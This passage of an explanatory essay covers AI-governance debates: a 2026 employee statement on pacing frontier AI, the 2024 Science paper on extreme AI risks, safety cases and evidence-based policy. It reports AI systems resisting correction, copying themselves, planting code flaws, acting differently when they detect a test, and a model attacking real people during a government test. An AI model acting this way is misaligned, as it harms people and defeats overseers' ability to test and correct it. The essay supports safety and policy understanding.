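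The signers wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said society might need more time, but competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

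The first day's list had 1,134 names. akrolsmir counted 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,300 within a week, and a later copy of the statement's site has 1,386. thezvi reproduces a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic, 3% of OpenAI and 2% of Google DeepMind. Senior people signed at a much higher rate.

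OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that at some point "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", while Anthropic pointed to its own research on recursive self-improvement. Song, a vice-president at Meta, and Dragan, a vice-president at Google, also signed, but thezvi reports no endorsement from either company. Their signatures still mark a change since 2023, most of all at Meta, whose chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed too.

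Unlike a pause, the request would let every company carry on training on the day a government accepted it. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had talked to many signers and said "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one. The work of making a pause possible would come before any decision to pause. Much of this work is verification because, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains, a company will slow down only if it can check that its rivals have. The pause letter had called for the stop first, in the hope that the means of checking it would follow.

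In her comment, Song explained that the order mattered because pacing, if it ever becomes necessary, "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis". She wanted any scheme to be based on measured risk and warned that "arbitrary thresholds" might stifle innovation without tracking the danger. She presumably meant thresholds like the pause letter's "more powerful than GPT-4".

The wording allowed for very different hopes. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace dangerous yet. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, signed but insisted that the United States keep its lead. Outside the companies, the Future of Life Institute welcomed the statement as a step in the right direction and argued for a verifiable pause. In *Gottheimer Supports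 “Pacing the Frontier” Petition*, Gottheimer (2026), a member of the US Congress, cited the escaped models as proof that AI needs "clear, mandatory rules", which is more than the employees had asked for.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, thought the statement gave up too much for this breadth. In a critique that thezvi quotes, he called it "softpedaling". He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that a bridge with such odds of collapsing would close at once. He also objected that "security measures" and "oversight" make the problem sound like one that ordinary methods can solve. The 2026 text does not use the word "extinction", which was in the 2023 statement that the same companies' leaders signed. thezvi agreed that the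 wording was soft but thought it was about as strong as it could be if so many senior employees were to sign it.

In August, Russell, who works for none of the companies, wrote about the statement in an article titled "Experts are warning: our AI arms race is putting humanity at risk". That summer he also sat on a Future of Life Institute panel that graded nine leading AI companies on safety and security.

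### Who would gain from pacing

When companies ask for regulation, critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. The suspicion is stronger here than it was over the pause letter because the signers work for the market leaders. Some signers shared it. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture and did not trust governments with such powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a start-up, wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. He signed because he thought a mechanism improvised during a crisis would be worse.

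In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) gave a similar warning from outside the industry. He argued that governments should take seriously an alarm that Anthropic raised in September, but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American companies.

The critics can find some support in Anthropic's other positions. In July, the company did not sign a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison (2026) reports that in a published response, it denied ever seeking a ban on them but called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation means training a new model on a stronger model's answers, and it is among the cheapest ways for a smaller company to catch up.

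Supporters reply that they want the same rules to apply to every company at once, with a government to verify them. Whether that would protect the leading companies depends on what the rules limit. A cap on how fast the most advanced systems may improve would hold back Anthropic, OpenAI and Google while others caught up. Expensive licences, or restrictions on open models and distillation, would help the leaders stay ahead. The signers asked for tools to pace "the frontier", which sounds like a cap, but they left the design to a government that many of their employers lobby.

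## The 2024 Science paper on managing extreme risks

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) described how advanced AI could escape human control and what companies and governments should do about it. The pause letter and the extinction statement had given little detail on how governments should regulate AI. A notice from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, also titled *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (CHAI, 2023), dates the paper's first version to 24 October, about a week before the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. *Science* published the revised version on 20 May 2024, the day before the second summit opened in Seoul.

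### What changed before publication

| | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 24, four of them from Berkeley | 25, five of them from Berkeley |
| Evidence of fast progress | Examples, but no yearly growth rates | Growth rates for spending, chips and algorithms |
| Research budgets | At least one-third for safety and ethical use | The same |
| Outside testing | Regulators get access before deployment | Auditors get access from the start of development |
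| Safety cases | Absent | Required of frontier developers |
| Power to stop | Governments can "pause development" | Governments can halt development and deployment |
| If-then commitments | Included | Included, as a basis for standards that bind everyone |

The fifth Berkeley author was Trevor Darrell, who is listed sixth in *Science* but is not on the 2023 author list. Neither version explains why he was added. He signed only the stricter *Science* version, so the 2023 version is not evidence of his views.

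The warning also became slightly firmer. In 2023 the authors wrote that unchecked AI could end in the marginalisation "or even extinction" of humanity, and in 2024 they dropped "even". They also added that they did not know whether technical research could solve the safety problems in time.

The 25 authors may not all have agreed to every word. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman died in March 2024, and readers asked online whether he should still be listed as a coauthor. The lead authors' side replied that he had approved the manuscript after peer review, including "all substantial content", and that the only later changes were prompted by the journal's editors. One reply added, with the caveat "if I remember right", that the other authors had no further round of approval for the final edits either.

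This matters little for the proposals, which were in the text before those edits, but more for anyone who wants to hold a coauthor to a specific phrase. For instance, the abstract of the authors' manuscript includes the words "in this short consensus paper", but the abstract that circulated with the link to *Science* does not. It is unclear when the phrase was removed or who agreed to the change.

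### From fast progress to loss of control

Bengio and colleagues begin with the speed of AI progress. They report that spending on training the most advanced models was tripling every year. AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient, which reduced the computation needed for the same result.

The paper does not combine these figures, but if the three gains are independent, they multiply to 3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5. Effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, would then grow about 10.5-fold a year. It would increase a thousandfold in just under three years, since 10.5³ is roughly 1,160.

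Spending contributes the most to this growth, multiplying by 27 over three years, compared with about 16 for algorithms and less than three for chips. It also has the clearest limit. The authors thought technology companies had enough cash to scale up their latest training runs by 100 to 1,000 times, and tripling every year would reach that limit in roughly four to six years. If budgets stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 3.5 a year and reach the thousandfold mark in about five and a half years, two and a half years later than if spending kept growing.

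A legislature that took three years to pass a law could end up regulating systems trained with a thousand times the effective compute of those it first debated. This helps explain why the authors wanted governments to prepare early. However, a model trained with a thousand times the compute is not a thousand times as capable, and nobody can use the growth in compute to predict when a particular ability will appear.

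Companies were trying to build autonomous systems that pursue goals and act in the world. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" gave two reasons why such systems might end up with goals nobody intended. First, the reward signal used in training usually captures only part of what developers want, so a system can learn to follow its instructions literally without doing what developers meant. Second, the training data never covers every situation, so a system that behaves well in training may pursue something harmful in a new one. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a fairly clear example of the first problem.

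A system with the wrong goal might then resist correction, because switching it off would stop it from reaching that goal. The authors suggest that such a system could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers, as computer worms do. AI assistants were already writing a substantial share of the world's code, so future ones could plant security flaws and exploit them later.

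People might also hand over control to AI systems that never schemed to get it. If AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, a company that pays people to check the AI's decisions will lose business to one that doesn't. Armies and governments would face the same pressure. This second route requires less speculation about the goals of AI systems, and it could happen even if every system did roughly what its owner asked.

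The first route depends heavily on the authors' claim that people would find it difficult to intervene if AI systems pursued these strategies "with sufficient skill". That is nearly true by definition, and the open question is whether systems will become that skilled before people learn to control them. The authors gave no probability. They argued instead that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation", which is persuasive for measures that impose little burden, such as incident reporting, but less so for stopping a technology that they thought could help cure diseases.

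### A third of the research budget

The authors asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. The money would go towards problems that bigger models alone do not solve, such as understanding how a model reaches its decisions, keeping its behaviour predictable in unfamiliar situations and detecting dangerous abilities before release.

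"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" does not explain why the share spent on safety should be a third and not a fifth or a half. It calls that share "comparable" to funding for AI capabilities, though a company that spent exactly a third on safety could spend twice as much on everything else. Gillian Hadfield, a coauthor then at the University of Toronto, said in the University of Oxford release that a third "should be the minimum". The 1–3% estimate is a poor guide to how far companies were from the target, because it counts publications instead of money and companies do not publish everything they do.

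The target would also be easy to game. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is safety work. Training it to follow instructions reliably arguably is too, but that also helps sell the product. Without a shared definition and published accounts, a company could reach one-third by relabelling existing work. The figure is more useful as a sign of scale. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" called for safety to become a main purpose of AI research, which would take more than a few extra grants.

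### Rules that tighten as AI improves

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposes requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches set capabilities, so that rules become strict if progress is fast and relax if it slows. This is meant to get around a disagreement about timing. People who expect dangerous AI soon usually want strict rules now, and people who expect it late, or never, do not.

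Regulators can only apply such rules if they know what companies are building. The authors therefore wanted developers of frontier AI to register their systems and report incidents, and governments to protect whistleblowers and monitor the use of supercomputers. Outside auditors would work on site from the start of development. They would have "white-box" access, which would let them examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. They could also fine-tune the model, because a little extra training can bring out an ability that it does not show in ordinary tests.

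All this requires expert staff. According to the University of Oxford release, the US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" also proposes holding developers liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including those that foreseeably follow from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they cannot predict. A company could not then excuse itself by saying that nobody knew what its model would do.

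Bengio and colleagues argued that governments would need stronger powers over exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could circumvent human control. They said governments should be ready to license development, keep AI out of key roles in society, demand security that can withstand hackers working for a state, and halt development and deployment until adequate protections exist. In 2024, they asked governments only to start building the capacity to use these powers.

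"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" called on companies to publish if-then commitments while laws were being prepared. Each commitment names a dangerous capability and the safety measure the company will take if it finds that capability in a model. For example, a developer might promise that if tests show a model can help someone make a pandemic pathogen, it will keep the model off the market until the safeguards have withstood outside attack.

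Licensing tends to favour large companies because they can afford lawyers and paperwork. The authors limited this danger by concentrating on the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and by asking regulators to spare academic research and small, predictable models. This protects a university laboratory or a start-up with a modest model but does less for a new company that wants to compete at the frontier, although a company that can afford the supercomputer can probably afford the licence.

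### Safety cases

The most demanding proposal is the safety case, in which a developer would identify how its system could cause harm, describe the safeguards, and argue from evidence that the system will not cross certain red lines. The claims must be falsifiable. Government experts and outside auditors would assess the argument against limits set by the state, and the developer would be liable if its claims proved false. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already work this way.

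The burden of proof moves from the regulator to the company. The authors thought this necessary because existing tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that fails a hacking test may pass a slightly different one, or pass the same one after further training.

An obvious objection to requiring developers to prove that their models are safe is that nobody knows how to test for this. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" acknowledges that researchers can only test large AI models by trial and error, and calls rigorous risk assessment for frontier systems "an open challenge". A developer can make a convincing case for a weak model by showing that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. If a model has that ability, the developer must show that the model won't use it or that the safeguards will hold, and both are much harder to show.

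"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argues that ignorance about a system's risks should count against building it. Applied strictly, this rule could stop development of the strongest models for years, as Russell's demand for proof of safety would. It is less clear that all his coauthors wanted that. The paper asks developers to keep risks "within acceptable limits" and leaves governments to decide what is acceptable, so the requirement could lead to anything from a moratorium to routine paperwork.

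### Song and evidence-based policy

Four months after the Science paper, Dawn Song co-wrote a text that seems to put the burden of proof back on the regulator. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". The only other Berkeley author among the 17 was Ion Stoica, also a computer scientist and a cofounder of the software companies Databricks and Anyscale.

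The text appeared during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed days later. Its 17 authors described strong regulation to mitigate extreme risks as one "extreme position" and no regulation as the other, and they called their own position "a third approach". Russell, by contrast, had presented the Science paper as a call for strict regulation.

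The two texts overlap more than these labels suggest. In both, Song and her coauthors said that scientists understood the risks poorly and that governments needed more information from developers. Bommasani and colleagues also proposed a "blueprint" matching possible developments, such as a model gaining a specific capability, to policy responses agreed in advance. This is very close to the automatic triggers in the Science paper. Someone could consistently oppose heavy rules until future systems are proven to have dangerous capabilities and support them after that.

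The Science paper and the September text conflict over what to do while the evidence is missing. Under the Science paper, developers bear the burden of showing that their risks are acceptable. The September text would have legislators hold off on major laws until they can show that the risks are real, because legislating without a clear understanding "may lead to more negative consequences than positive outcomes". In her later comment on Pacing the Frontier, Song wanted tools prepared early but any slowdown based on measured risk. This is a reasonable attempt to hold both positions, but it leaves open who must measure the risk and who has to wait for the result.

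Some of the criticism came from David Krueger, who had coauthored the Science paper with her. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued that requiring a high standard of evidence can prevent that evidence from ever appearing. They pointed out that companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens.

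They proposed first passing laws that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and disclose, and settling the harder questions later. They called the 17 authors' milestones "unworkably vague" and compared demands for more proof with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. They also found that five of the 17, including Stoica, had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Song was not among the five, although she had declared a post at Oasis Labs in May.

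The tobacco comparison shows how companies can misuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that these authors did. The point about disclosure laws is stronger, since a government cannot meet a high standard of evidence if the companies hold the evidence.

The group seems to have accepted some of this. A successor appeared in *Science* in July 2025 with 20 authors, four of them from Berkeley: Song, Stoica, Jennifer Chayes and Emma Pierson. It does not demand a "high evidentiary standard". The authors warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty, and they disclosed Stoica's posts at Databricks and Anyscale. They asked governments to make developers reveal more about their safety practices, and wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test AI models in good faith. They did not ask for licensing or a power to halt development, so the successor is closer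 to the 2024 *Science* paper on transparency than on control.

### What came of the plan

The Science paper by Bengio and colleagues found a wide academic audience. Tsinghua University in Beijing, where three of the coauthors worked, published a full Chinese translation, and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's research portal lists 232 Scopus citations for the paper.

Some of the transparency measures became law in California in 2025, through SB 53. Recommendations in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani and Singer, 2025), on which Song was a senior adviser, informed the law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require developers to prove that a model is safe before they build it.

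Meanwhile, proof has become harder to provide. Bengio and colleagues had warned that advanced systems, "like humans", might behave differently under evaluation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of test transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not establish whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, as cheema complains, so the result does not prove that the model was faking good behaviour. But a developer who cites good test results as evidence now has to explain why they would hold outside the test.

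The reverse mistake can also be dangerous. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an earlier Anthropic model tried to attack real people during a British government cybersecurity test. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. UK AISI, the government institute that ran the test, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

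Companies did adopt if-then commitments, but Anthropic's example shows how easily a company can revise them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses the company of abandoning promises to pause unsafe development and removing key thresholds for AI that improves itself when it changed the policy in February 2026. The institute is campaigning against Anthropic, so its description is not neutral. It also quotes the company's October filing for its stock market listing, which warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If the institute is right about the change, Anthropic weakened its commitments months before it said it might soon meet one of the conditions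 that trigger them. The Science paper presented such commitments only as a stopgap until regulation.

Outside scrutiny has advanced further, though on the companies' terms. Anthropic now writes risk reports, which, like safety cases, explain why the developer considers the danger acceptable. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected future reviews to have different terms. The Science paper called for on-site access to models, which goes well beyond reading a company's report.

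In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised the White House that they would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, including controls to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The companies will choose the auditors, whereas *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the 2024 Science paper, called for regulators to require that auditors be given access. The six companies include Google, where Dragan works, and Meta, where Song works, but not Amazon,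 which employs Abbeel.
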